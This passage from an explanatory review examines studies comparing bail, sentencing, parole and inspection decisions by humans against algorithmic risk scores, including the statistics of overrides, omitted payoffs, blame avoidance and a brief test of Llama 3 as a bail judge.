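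The comparisons below are therefore between a stronger third of the judges and a weaker two thirds. They may help explain why some judges do better than others, but they don't describe the few who may have beaten the algorithm.

### A model of the judges' own decisions

The two groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. For example, both were less likely to release people who were already on probation or parole than others with the same risk score, and by similar amounts. None of the 12 inputs in the comparison had a significantly different effect on the two groups' decisions.

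Angelova and colleagues then built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from those inputs, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. They estimated the misconduct rate that would have resulted if the judges had always followed their own usual pattern, while keeping each judge's release rate the same. Whatever gap remains comes from departures from that pattern. The figures are in percentage points relative to the algorithm, with standard errors in brackets, and positive numbers mean more misconduct:

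| | Stronger 19 judges | Weaker 43 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | −1.5 (0.7) | +3.5 (0.5) |
| Their usual pattern | +0.2 (0.6) | +0.7 (0.6) |
| Effect of departing from the pattern | −1.7 (0.7) | +2.8 (0.5) |

Both groups would have done about as well as the algorithm, or slightly worse, if they had followed their usual pattern. When they departed from that pattern, the stronger judges did better and the weaker judges did worse. The researchers conclude that the stronger judges were using private information well and that the weaker ones were mostly adding noise.

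This is suggestive, but part of the result comes from how the researchers defined the groups. They put judges in the stronger group because few of the people those judges released committed misconduct. If some of these judges were just lucky, their luck would appear in the last row of the table, because a model of their usual pattern can't reproduce it. A cleaner test would classify judges by their earlier cases and compare them with the model on their later ones.

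A second puzzle is where the stronger judges got their information. Judges in this court generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. They then announced the decision by video in a hearing that usually lasted under five minutes, normally without questioning the defendant. Prosecutors almost never attended. The judges therefore had little opportunity to learn anything that wasn't in the report.

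The researchers had copies of these reports and recorded much of what the algorithm ignored, including homelessness, a missing telephone number, violent charges and any warnings from the court's pretrial staff. When they added these facts to the model, the stronger judges' unexplained advantage fell only from 1.74 points to 1.67. These judges' success may be due to luck or to private information. If private information explains it, most of that information must be in details the researchers didn't record, in how the judges combined the facts, or in what they learned at the hearing.

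Judges differed somewhat in which recorded facts they paid attention to. The weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address than otherwise similar defendants, while the stronger judges were only 3 points less likely to do so. The researchers say an out-of-state address didn't predict misconduct particularly well, but they don't report the figures.

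### After a shocking case

Judges' reactions to other people's crimes are the clearest example of their using information they would do better to ignore. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony, such as murder or rape, while on pretrial release. Usually another judge had released him. Such cases are rare and reveal almost nothing about the next defendant.

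Angelova and colleagues compared judges' decisions before and after the first such case in the data. Release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts (standard error 1.7) and were back to normal by the fourth. The extra detentions were mainly harsh overrides. Misconduct among the people the judges released hardly changed, which suggests that the judges had not become better at spotting danger, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall in misconduct.

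The effect was uneven. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rates didn't fall at all. The difference between the two groups of judges is just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06), so the evidence that judges overreacted is stronger than the evidence that only the weaker ones did.

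### Police background, bail conditions and what judges say

Years of experience, sex, race, party and legal training didn't reliably predict which judges did well, but a career in the police predicted worse performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, and their misconduct rates relative to the algorithm were 2.5 points higher than other judges' (standard error 0.7). The researchers tested several characteristics, so one might look important by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference in misconduct rates. They suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, though nothing in the data tests this explanation.

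The two groups also set different conditions for release. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. The stronger ones were 13 points more likely to require supervision and 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment.

This complicates the study's idea of skill. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better than her colleagues at identifying dangerous people. Kolesár and colleagues explain that comparisons between judges usually assume a judge affects defendants' behavior only through the main decision, and that other conditions she sets can violate this assumption. The stronger judges might then be adding something useful that has little to do with predicting risk, perhaps private information about what a defendant needs.

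The same problem could affect the extrapolation. If lenient judges set more effective conditions, those conditions would lower their misconduct rates, and the line would underestimate the misconduct rate that would result if everyone were released under ordinary conditions.

The researchers also asked the judges what they considered when deciding whether to require money bail, and 28 of the 62 answered. Compared with the weaker judges, the stronger ones reported putting more weight on facts such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race and gender. This fits the rest of the evidence, but the sample is small, the judges answered more than a year after the study period ended, and they may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

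### Judges with other aims

A judge may look unskilled simply because she has a goal other than preventing misconduct. The law in this city forbids other goals, but judges may have them anyway.

A judge might worry much more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each kind of misconduct separately, and then with each offence weighted by its estimated cost to society. In the weighted version, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Of the judges who did worse than the algorithm in the main analysis, more than 90% still did.

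Sacrificing accuracy to treat racial groups more equally doesn't explain the weaker judges' poor results. The researchers compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, but judges with smaller gaps also tended to be more accurate.

Judges may also be more lenient towards certain defendants, such as the young. If that explained the results, judges should do much better when they are compared with the algorithm only on defendants of the same type. The researchers split the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

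As in the New York research, these checks can't rule out leniency based on family circumstances or other facts missing from the data. Judges may also consider their own careers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that bail judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before they stood for re-election.

### Would judges do better with more to go on?

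A five-minute video hearing is a weak test of human discretion. A judge who questioned defendants and heard from both lawyers would have more information that the algorithm lacks, and might override it more successfully. She would also have more chances to be misled by a defendant's manner.

Private information may play just as small a role in other courts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines bail hearings for minor offences in Harris County, Texas, and finds that small formulas based on court data can reproduce most of the judges' decisions. In some cases, though, the judges differed substantially in how they treated similar defendants. If a simple formula can reproduce a judge's decisions, she is using either little private information or information that closely tracks the recorded facts.

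Nobody has yet shown how far the mid-Atlantic results apply to courts with longer hearings or other algorithms. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that comparisons between human and algorithmic predictions give mixed results and that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions.

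## A randomised trial of bail recommendations

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a bail algorithm's recommendation in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing the recommendation did not detectably change the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that always following the algorithm would have led to more needless cash bail. This seems to contradict the 62-judge study, in which about 90% of judges did worse than their risk score at the same release rate.

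### The trial

The algorithm is the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use. It calculates three scores from the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. Two scores rate the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula combines the scores with other considerations, such as the type of charge, to produce a recommendation. The researchers reduced the recommendation to either a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which requires him to deposit money first.

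In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases enrolled, and include only each person's first hearing in the study. The 2025 article still uses these interim data and presents the results as an illustration of its method.

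The descriptions of the trial don't give the number of judges. They mostly refer to "the judge", and Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, so the results may describe only one judge or a few.

The judge had plenty of information that the algorithm did not. Every file contained a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes explained how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest.

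### How often the judge and the algorithm disagreed

The preprint of the article, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives these counts:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge chose a signature bond, algorithm cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge chose cash bail, algorithm a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
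| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| **All disagreements** | **284 (30.1%)** | **232 (24.5%)** |

Seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with the algorithm by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the recommendation. The algorithm recommended it in about 36% of cases, so it was usually the harsher of the two when they disagreed.

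Only the second column contains overrides. The judge overrode 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond.

### Comparing error rates that nobody can measure

The researchers count two kinds of mistake. One is a missed risk, where the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime or misses court. The other is needless cash bail, where the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Court records show every missed risk, but they can't show which cash bail was needless because of the selective labels problem.

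Random assignment makes it possible to measure how the recommendation changed the error rate without knowing the error rate itself. The new-crime counts from Imai and colleagues show how:

1. Without the recommendation, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 defendants. Of these, 211 committed a new crime and 494 didn't.
2. With the recommendation, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 948 defendants. Of these, 202 committed a new crime and 503 didn't.
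3. Missed risks therefore fell from 22.38% of all cases to 21.31%, a drop of 1.07 points.
4. Let s be the share of all defendants who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows s, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance decided who went into which.
5. Every one of these harmless defendants got either a signature bond or needless cash bail. Those with signature bonds were 52.39% of cases without the recommendation and 53.06% with it. Needless cash bail was therefore s − 52.39% without it and s − 53.06% with it.
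6. When we subtract one from the other, s disappears. Needless cash bail fell by 0.67 points, whatever s is.
7. Adding the two changes together, the error rate fell by 1.74 points.

The judge's error rate without the recommendation could still be anything from 22% to 48%. It is 22% if everyone who got cash bail would have committed a crime on a signature bond, and 48% if none of them would have. The error rate with the recommendation is just as uncertain, but the uncertainty cancels out when the two rates are compared.

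The method also works when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If needless cash bail is c times as bad as a missed risk, the change in total harm is:

change in missed risks − c × change in harmless defendants given signature bonds

D'Amour points out that the same answer can be calculated from two figures that many institutions already track: the share of people they accept, and the share of all cases in which they accept someone and the outcome is bad. A lender that randomly showed an algorithm's advice to some of its loan officers could use this method without knowing whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

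Unlike imputation, this method doesn't require researchers to know everything the judge knew. But it assumes that the recommendation affects a defendant's behaviour only by changing the kind of bond he gets. That would be false if, for example, the judge used the scores to decide who needed drug testing or monitoring.

The method also assumes that seeing the recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who has read hundreds of printouts may learn to guess what the next one would contain, which would make the recommendations look less useful than they are. The researchers report evidence against such effects, but gradual learning would be hard to detect.

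### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

In no part of the trial did the algorithm make the final decision. Researchers can still calculate its recommendation for every case and compare it with what the judge did. The 943 cases without a recommendation fall into three sets:

- In 659 cases the judge and the algorithm chose the same thing, so any mistakes were the same.
- In 195 cases the judge gave a signature bond and the algorithm would have set cash bail. We know how these defendants behaved.
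- In 89 cases the judge set cash bail and the algorithm would have given a signature bond. We don't know how these defendants would have behaved on one.

Let x be the number of the 195 who committed a crime, and k the unknown number of the 89 who would have done so on a signature bond. The algorithm is wrong about the other 195 − x people in the first of these sets, and about k people in the second. The judge is wrong about x and 89 − k. The algorithm's mistakes minus the judge's are therefore:

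(195 − x + k) − (x + 89 − k) = 106 − 2x + 2k

If x is 60, the algorithm makes 14 fewer mistakes than the judge when k is 0, and 164 more when k is 89. Random assignment can't remove this uncertainty as it did before, because no group of defendants received the algorithm's decisions.

The range is a little narrower for the cases with a recommendation because fewer outcomes are missing. In those cases, the judge gave signature bonds to 543 of the 613 people whom the algorithm would have released, compared with 510 of 599 in the other group.

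The same arithmetic shows that the algorithm was almost bound to recommend more needless cash bail than the judge set, which is one of the trial's main results. It recommended cash bail for 106 more people than the judge did, and most defendants don't commit a new crime. The number of needless cash bail cases under the algorithm minus the number under the judge is 106 − x + k, which is above zero for every possible k unless at least 106 of the 195 committed a crime. That would be 54% of them, while only 30% of everyone with a signature bond did so.

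### No detectable gain from the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes when the judge saw the recommendation. The same was true within each racial group and each sex. Seeing the recommendation also did not noticeably improve the judge's choice of which cash bail recommendations to reject.

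They describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a useful improvement. A rough calculation from the raw counts for new crime gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, though adjusting for defendants' characteristics may narrow it. The recommendation increased agreement by only 5.6 points, so even if every extra agreement had replaced a mistake with a correct decision, the improvement would have been within the margin of error.

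The first analysis by Imai and colleagues also found little overall effect on decisions, but it found some signs that the recommendation made the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men whom the researchers estimated to be risky. In the raw counts, cash bail fell from 21% to 16% for women and rose from 26% to 28% for men, changes small enough to be due to chance.

### More needless cash bail from the algorithm alone

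The algorithm alone would have set more needless cash bail than the judge for all three outcomes. It didn't reliably miss fewer risks in return. Whether its decisions were worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is:

| Outcome | Share of defendants | More needless cash bail from the algorithm? | More mistakes in total? | Judge clearly better if needless cash bail is at least this many times as bad as a missed risk |
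|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 18% | Yes | Unclear | 1.63 |
| New crime | 25% | Yes | Unclear | 1.78 |
| New violent crime | 5% | Yes | Yes | 0.35 |

According to the article's abstract, replacing the judge with the algorithm worsens classification performance. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the overall results clearly support this only for violent crime. The preprint's introduction also claims that the algorithm makes significantly more mistakes than the judge on missed court dates, but that is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1.63 later in the paper. For new crimes, the algorithm made significantly more mistakes than the judge among non-white defendants.

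The figures for missed court dates warrant extra caution because the data changed between analyses. The share of defendants who missed court was 29% in the first analysis and 18% in the later one.

The result for violent crime is the clearest, but it mostly reflects the fact that the algorithm recommends cash bail more often than judges set it. Only 5% of defendants committed a violent crime, so by this standard nearly all cash bail is unnecessary, and whichever of the two chooses it less often will make fewer mistakes.

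The algorithm was never clearly better than the judge, even when the researchers treated a missed risk as 100 times as bad as needless cash bail. But the method was very unlikely to show that it was better. If only missed risks matter, we can be certain that the algorithm beats the judge only if it would catch more people than it could possibly miss. In the simple calculation above, more than 89 of the 195 would have to commit a crime. Using both groups lowers this threshold somewhat, but violent crime is still far too rare to meet it.

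The researchers also compared the algorithm with the judge who had seen its recommendation. This is the trial's most direct test of overrides, because the two differ only where the judge overrode. The results were similar, so the overrides as a whole reduced needless cash bail. However, lenient overrides outnumbered harsh ones 162 to 70, and an imbalance that large would have reduced needless cash bail even if the judge had picked the defendants at random. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge had useful private information.

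Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the algorithm's recommendation. For new crime, the best rule was to show it only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. This would lower the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### A large language model as the judge

In the 2024 preprint, the researchers also tested Llama 3, an open model that Meta released that year. They gave it the facts that go into the Public Safety Assessment, told it to imagine being a judge in Dane County, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. They instructed it to weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed court dates and new crimes.

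Llama 3's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. They would have led to more needless cash bail for every outcome, in every racial group and for both sexes. In general, they didn't miss significantly fewer risks than the judge did.

This result is weak evidence of what language models can do now. Llama 3 is more than two years old, it didn't have the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, and the researchers didn't train it on local outcomes. They also asked it for a yes-or-no answer, which tested its ability to rank defendants together with its threshold for recommending cash bail. A model that ranks defendants well will still do badly on this test if it recommends cash bail too readily.

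### Why the judge did better here than in the 62-judge study

The same problem may explain why the two bail studies seem to disagree. Ben-Michael and colleagues score the algorithm at its own threshold, after choosing how heavily to weigh each type of mistake. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm's threshold so that it releases defendants at the same rate as each judge, so they compare only how well the algorithm and the judge rank defendants. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its threshold is too harsh. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, not a finding of either study.

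Suppose a score sorts 1,000 defendants into five groups of 200. From the safest group to the riskiest, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 people would commit a crime if released on a signature bond. The algorithm recommends cash bail for the two riskiest groups. The judge sets cash bail for only 200 people, of whom 70 would have committed a crime on a signature bond. The score's riskiest 200 include 90 such people, so the judge ranks defendants less well than the score does.

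| | Cash bail | Needless cash bail | Missed risks | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm at its own threshold | 400 | 260 | 60 | 320 |
| Judge | 200 | 130 | 130 | 260 |
| Algorithm at the judge's rate | 200 | 110 | 110 | 220 |

A study like the one in Dane County would compare the first two rows and correctly find that the judge makes fewer mistakes. A study like the one by Angelova and colleagues would compare the last two and also correctly find that the algorithm does better, because among the 800 people released, 16.3% commit a crime under the judge and 13.8% under the algorithm.

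The first comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed risk is more than about 1.9 times as bad as needless cash bail, the algorithm does better than the judge even at its own harsh threshold.

When the two mistakes are equally bad, counting mistakes favours leniency. In this example, giving everyone a signature bond would produce 200 mistakes, fewer than any row in the table, because even the riskiest group has a risk below 50%. The Dane County data appear to be similar. Imai and colleagues estimated that a signature bond was the best choice for the vast majority of defendants, unless a missed risk was much worse than a needlessly harsh decision. A judge can therefore beat the algorithm on this measure just by setting cash bail less often.

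Whether the algorithm is harsher than the judge varies by place. It was harsher in Wisconsin, but in a related trial in Utah the judges were much harsher than the algorithm. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, which used the same assessment and calculated the scores in the same way, but with a different local formula. Without seeing the recommendation, judges set cash bail against the algorithm's advice in 52.7% of all cases and gave release against its advice in only 5%. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of defendants released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%.

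The algorithm may also have ranked defendants poorly, so the threshold may not be the whole explanation. In the first Dane County analysis, Imai and colleagues found that cash bail was the best choice only slightly more often when the algorithm recommended it than when it didn't. They called the recommendation "only mildly informative". If they are right, the judge might have beaten the algorithm even at the same rate of cash bail.

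The studies differ in other ways too:

- **The algorithm.** The mid-Atlantic city used a different points system and its own rule for recommending detention.
- **The hearing.** The Dane County judge sometimes heard from both lawyers about the defendant's life and the arrest, while judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly relied on a written report.
- **The decision.** In Dane County, cash bail counts as the harsh decision even if the defendant pays and goes home. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who pays as released.
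- **The sample.** The Dane County data are much smaller and may describe a single judge, who could simply be one of the minority who do better than an algorithm.

A more direct test would be to relax the algorithm's threshold in Dane County until it recommended cash bail in 25% of cases, as often as the judge set it, and then compare the algorithm with the judge again. But the trial may not be able to settle the question, because a more lenient algorithm would release more of the people for whom the judge set cash bail, and the records don't show how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

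## Overrides that serve another goal or incentive

In the 62-judge study, the law required judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new offences, so the researchers could reasonably score them on those alone. Many other decision-makers have several legitimate aims. A sentencing judge may also weigh deterrence and retribution, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, and a child welfare call worker may consider more than the outcome the risk score predicts. A researcher who measures only one of these aims can mistake a deliberate choice for a bad prediction. Economists call this the problem of omitted payoffs.

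### A judge who spares the riskier defendant

Suppose a judge has to choose between jail and a community sentence for each of two defendants, and she knows their risks exactly. The 30-year-old has a 30% chance of committing a new felony if he isn't jailed, and the 19-year-old has a 40% chance. She assigns 10 units of harm to a new felony, 2.5 to jailing the older man, and 5 to jailing the younger one. The younger man's figure is higher because she thinks teenagers are less to blame for their actions and that jail damages them more.

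| Defendant | Expected harm from a new felony | Harm from jail | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 3 | 2.5 | Jail |
| 19-year-old | 4 | 5 | Community sentence |

An algorithm with a threshold of 35% would recommend the opposite in both cases, so she has made one harsh override and one lenient one. Across 100 such pairs, her decisions lead to 40 new felonies, compared with 30 if she followed the algorithm. A researcher who counts only felonies will conclude that she ranked the two men backwards. But by her own weights, her decisions cause 6.5 units of harm per pair, and the algorithm's would cause 8.

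A second judge might count jail as 2.5 units for everyone but wrongly believe that the 19-year-old's risk is only 20%. He would make the same two decisions as the first judge. Unlike hers, his lenient override would be a mistake, but the court records would look identical. Neither override adds information about risk, because the algorithm already has the defendants' ages.

### Young defendants in Virginia

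Virginia's courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Virginia had abolished parole. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article on risk scores in sentencing, the state wanted to imprison fewer nonviolent offenders to offset longer prison stays for violent ones. The algorithm therefore recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people with low scores, but judges made the final decision.

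Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just above and just below the low-risk cut-off. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the recommendation clearly influenced judges. But judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people the algorithm recommended for one.

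Judges may have made some of these harsh overrides because alternatives to jail were unavailable. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews, found that use of the Virginia score depended partly on whether a community had alternative programmes. A judge who jails a low-risk drug offender because the county has no treatment programme may agree with the algorithm about both his risk and the right sentence.

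To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after Virginia introduced the score. Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low ones, but the number of people sent to jail or prison showed no net change. The share of people convicted of a new felony within three years rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points (standard error 0.5), so a meaningful drop in reoffending is unlikely.

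Leniency towards the young is part of the explanation. Defendants under 23 had much higher risk scores than older ones, because age is one of the best predictors of crime. The score's introduction raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the appendix to Stevenson and Doleac's published paper, young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same risk score, the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines and the same judge.

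The judges' leniency toward young defendants looks more like a goal than an error. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, and these judges could see both the defendant's age and risk score. The data can't rule out that some of them also underestimated how often young people reoffend.

The score was also a weak predictor, so following it strictly might not have prevented much crime. It scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Stevenson and Doleac's own machine learning model, which used more data, reached only 0.59. In the version published in 2024, they estimate that following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

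Judges also departed from the score along racial lines. In the same comparison, Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer than those of other defendants. The gap hardly changed when the researchers also controlled for a risk score that used race as a predictor, so higher predicted risk doesn't explain it. The cause could be racial bias or facts about the cases that the data don't include. Statewide, introducing the score had no detectable effect on racial gaps in sentencing. But the gaps widened in the courts that responded to it most, partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Even when judges override a score consistently, they can therefore be acting on prejudice rather than principle.

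Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research, including the New York bail study, may have overstated judges' prediction errors because bail judges also dislike jailing young people. That reluctance cannot explain all of the errors. Rambachan found systematic mistakes even after allowing each judge's threshold to vary with age, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in their 62-judge study did worse than the risk score even when they compared defendants of similar age.

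### Closer supervision in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole officers in Georgia, is more favourable to overrides. It examines people released on parole between 2013 and 2015. A score from 1 to 10 determined whether the algorithm recommended standard, high or specialised supervision. The study focuses on 8,352 people whose scores were next to one of the two cut-offs. Officers overrode the recommendation for 2,195 of them.

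People whom officers moved to a higher level had a three-year rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower than people whose officers followed the algorithm. The rate for people whom officers moved to a lower level was about the same as when officers followed the algorithm. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that harsh overrides reduce reoffending and that lenient ones save resources without increasing it.

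The design doesn't support such a firm conclusion. They say that Georgia assigned officers to parolees at random, but their regressions don't use this and only compare people with and without overrides, adjusting for recorded facts such as criminal history. To use the random assignment, they would have to compare everyone supervised by officers who often raise the level with everyone supervised by officers who rarely do. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of harsh overrides, with 1,254 in one table and figures that add up to 941 in another. Powell worked for the state agency that supervises parolees.

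Closer supervision may have prevented some crimes, but officers may also have chosen people who were already at lower risk of rearrest. Assamidanov and Powell think officers more likely chose people at higher risk, because the people officers moved up had more convictions for violence. But those people were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crimes, all of which usually mean a lower chance of rearrest.

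Omitted payoffs could explain this pattern. The study counts any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour, so shoplifting counts as much as murder. An officer who worries mainly about violence would sensibly supervise a man with two assault convictions more closely than a habitual shoplifter, even if the shoplifter is more likely to be rearrested within three years. To find out whether officers were doing this successfully, researchers would need to count violent arrests separately and distinguish the effect of supervision from the effect of whom the officers chose to supervise.

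### Recommendations as political cover

Virginia also introduced a risk score for sex offenders, which could lengthen the recommended sentence for those at high risk but couldn't shorten it for anyone. The average sentence for sex offenders nevertheless fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. In interviews, many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

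Albright tests this kind of explanation more directly with the Kentucky natural experiment. Soon after an arrest, a court officer phoned the judge with details of the case, which could include whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. These levels came from a score between 0 and 24 that the judge didn't hear. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (a score below 14), but the scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

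The new recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. It applied to about 90% of cases, while judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail.

Albright compared defendants just below 14 points with defendants just above. Before the law, those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. At 14 points, judges released only 16% of defendants without money bail, so the difference of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

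The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so its effect may not have come from the recommendation alone. To separate the two, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there rose only from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which implies that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

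Albright explains the result with a model in which judges care about blame. In a simplified form, a judge sets money bail if:

p × m > q × d

Here p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if the judge releases him without money bail, and m is the blame she would face if he did. The chance that money bail would keep him in jail is q, and d is the burden on her of detaining him.

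If q is 50%, d is 2 and m is 5, she sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 20%. If a recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature, m might fall to 4, which would raise her threshold to 25%. She would then set money bail for a defendant with a 22% risk before the law but not after it, even though her assessment of him is the same.

If this is right, many of the judges' earlier decisions to set money bail did not mean they thought the defendant was more dangerous than the score indicated. Their later agreement with the algorithm also doesn't show that they had come to accept its risk estimates.

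Judges may have been avoiding blame, but they may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. Another possibility is that their beliefs changed. The risk levels came without percentages, so judges may have concluded from the recommendation that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had thought. One result counts against this explanation. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and judges presumably already knew that these people were low risk.

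The incentive didn't affect all defendants equally. In another version of the paper, Albright reports that judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, which widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with the same score received lenient bail.

Elections also change the consequences of a decision without changing what a judge knows about a defendant. The election study by Angelova and colleagues covers 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, of whom 17 faced re-election in 2017. The judges normally released about two thirds of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Those facing re-election made fewer of these lenient overrides just before the vote, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Judges are unlikely to have less private information about defendants just before an election than just after it, so fear of blame probably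 affected some of these decisions.

Misconduct rates changed little during the campaign, so giving up some lenient overrides seems to have done little for public safety. This is mild evidence that those overrides had been reasonable. But only 17 judges were on the ballot, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Overriding to look skilled

Fear of blame encourages people to follow an algorithm, but wanting to look competent can lead them to override it. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) models how this could happen even if everyone is rational.

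A worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. He is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and only he knows which. His own judgement is more accurate than the algorithm's prediction if he is skilled and less accurate if he is not. His manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and the outcome. The worker wants the manager to think he is skilled.

The firm would like skilled workers to use their own judgement and unskilled workers to copy the algorithm. If they did, only skilled workers would override it, so anyone who overrode it would look skilled, even if he turned out to be wrong. Unskilled workers would therefore start overriding it too. Weitzner shows that in the model's only informative equilibrium, skilled workers always give their own opinion and unskilled workers sometimes do so when they disagree with the algorithm.

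In Weitzner's numerical example, skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. The ideal arrangement would be right 61% of the time. In equilibrium, unskilled workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5% of the cases where they disagree with it, and overall accuracy falls to 58.5%, which is worse than the firm would do with the algorithm alone.

With the same numbers, skilled workers' overrides would be right about 52% of the time and unskilled workers' about 45%, compared with 40% for random overrides. Even the unskilled workers' overrides contain some information, but not enough to justify making them. Reputation harms the firm here by encouraging people with weak information to act on it, but well-informed people's overrides remain informative.

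A firm could remove the incentive by hiding the algorithm's prediction from the manager, so that she couldn't tell when a worker had overridden it. But she would also learn less about which workers are skilled. Weitzner thinks the model best fits important decisions that workers make only occasionally, because a manager who sees hundreds of outcomes soon learns who is good. In the model, a concern for reputation can cause bad overrides, but nobody has shown that it caused those in the bail or hiring studies.

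### Restaurant inspectors who skipped the list

Researchers can check whether overrides serve a decision-maker's other aims if those aims can be measured. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues did this for restaurant inspectors in a large US city.

In early 2016, inspectors ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then added the restaurants that two algorithms ranked as most likely to break health rules, and shuffled the list. One algorithm used only each restaurant's average number of past violations, while the other also used data from the review site Yelp. The city asked inspectors to work down the list in order. It told them that it had used data to help choose the additions, but didn't mention an algorithm.

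Inspectors visited 58% of the top-ranked restaurants that only they had picked, but 27–29% of those that only one of the algorithms had picked. Skipping one of the algorithms' restaurants is a lenient override, since it spares the restaurant an inspection. Among the restaurants they visited, the inspectors' own choices averaged 6.8 violation points, and the algorithms' choices averaged about five points more. The scale gives one point for a minor problem and five for a serious risk of illness.

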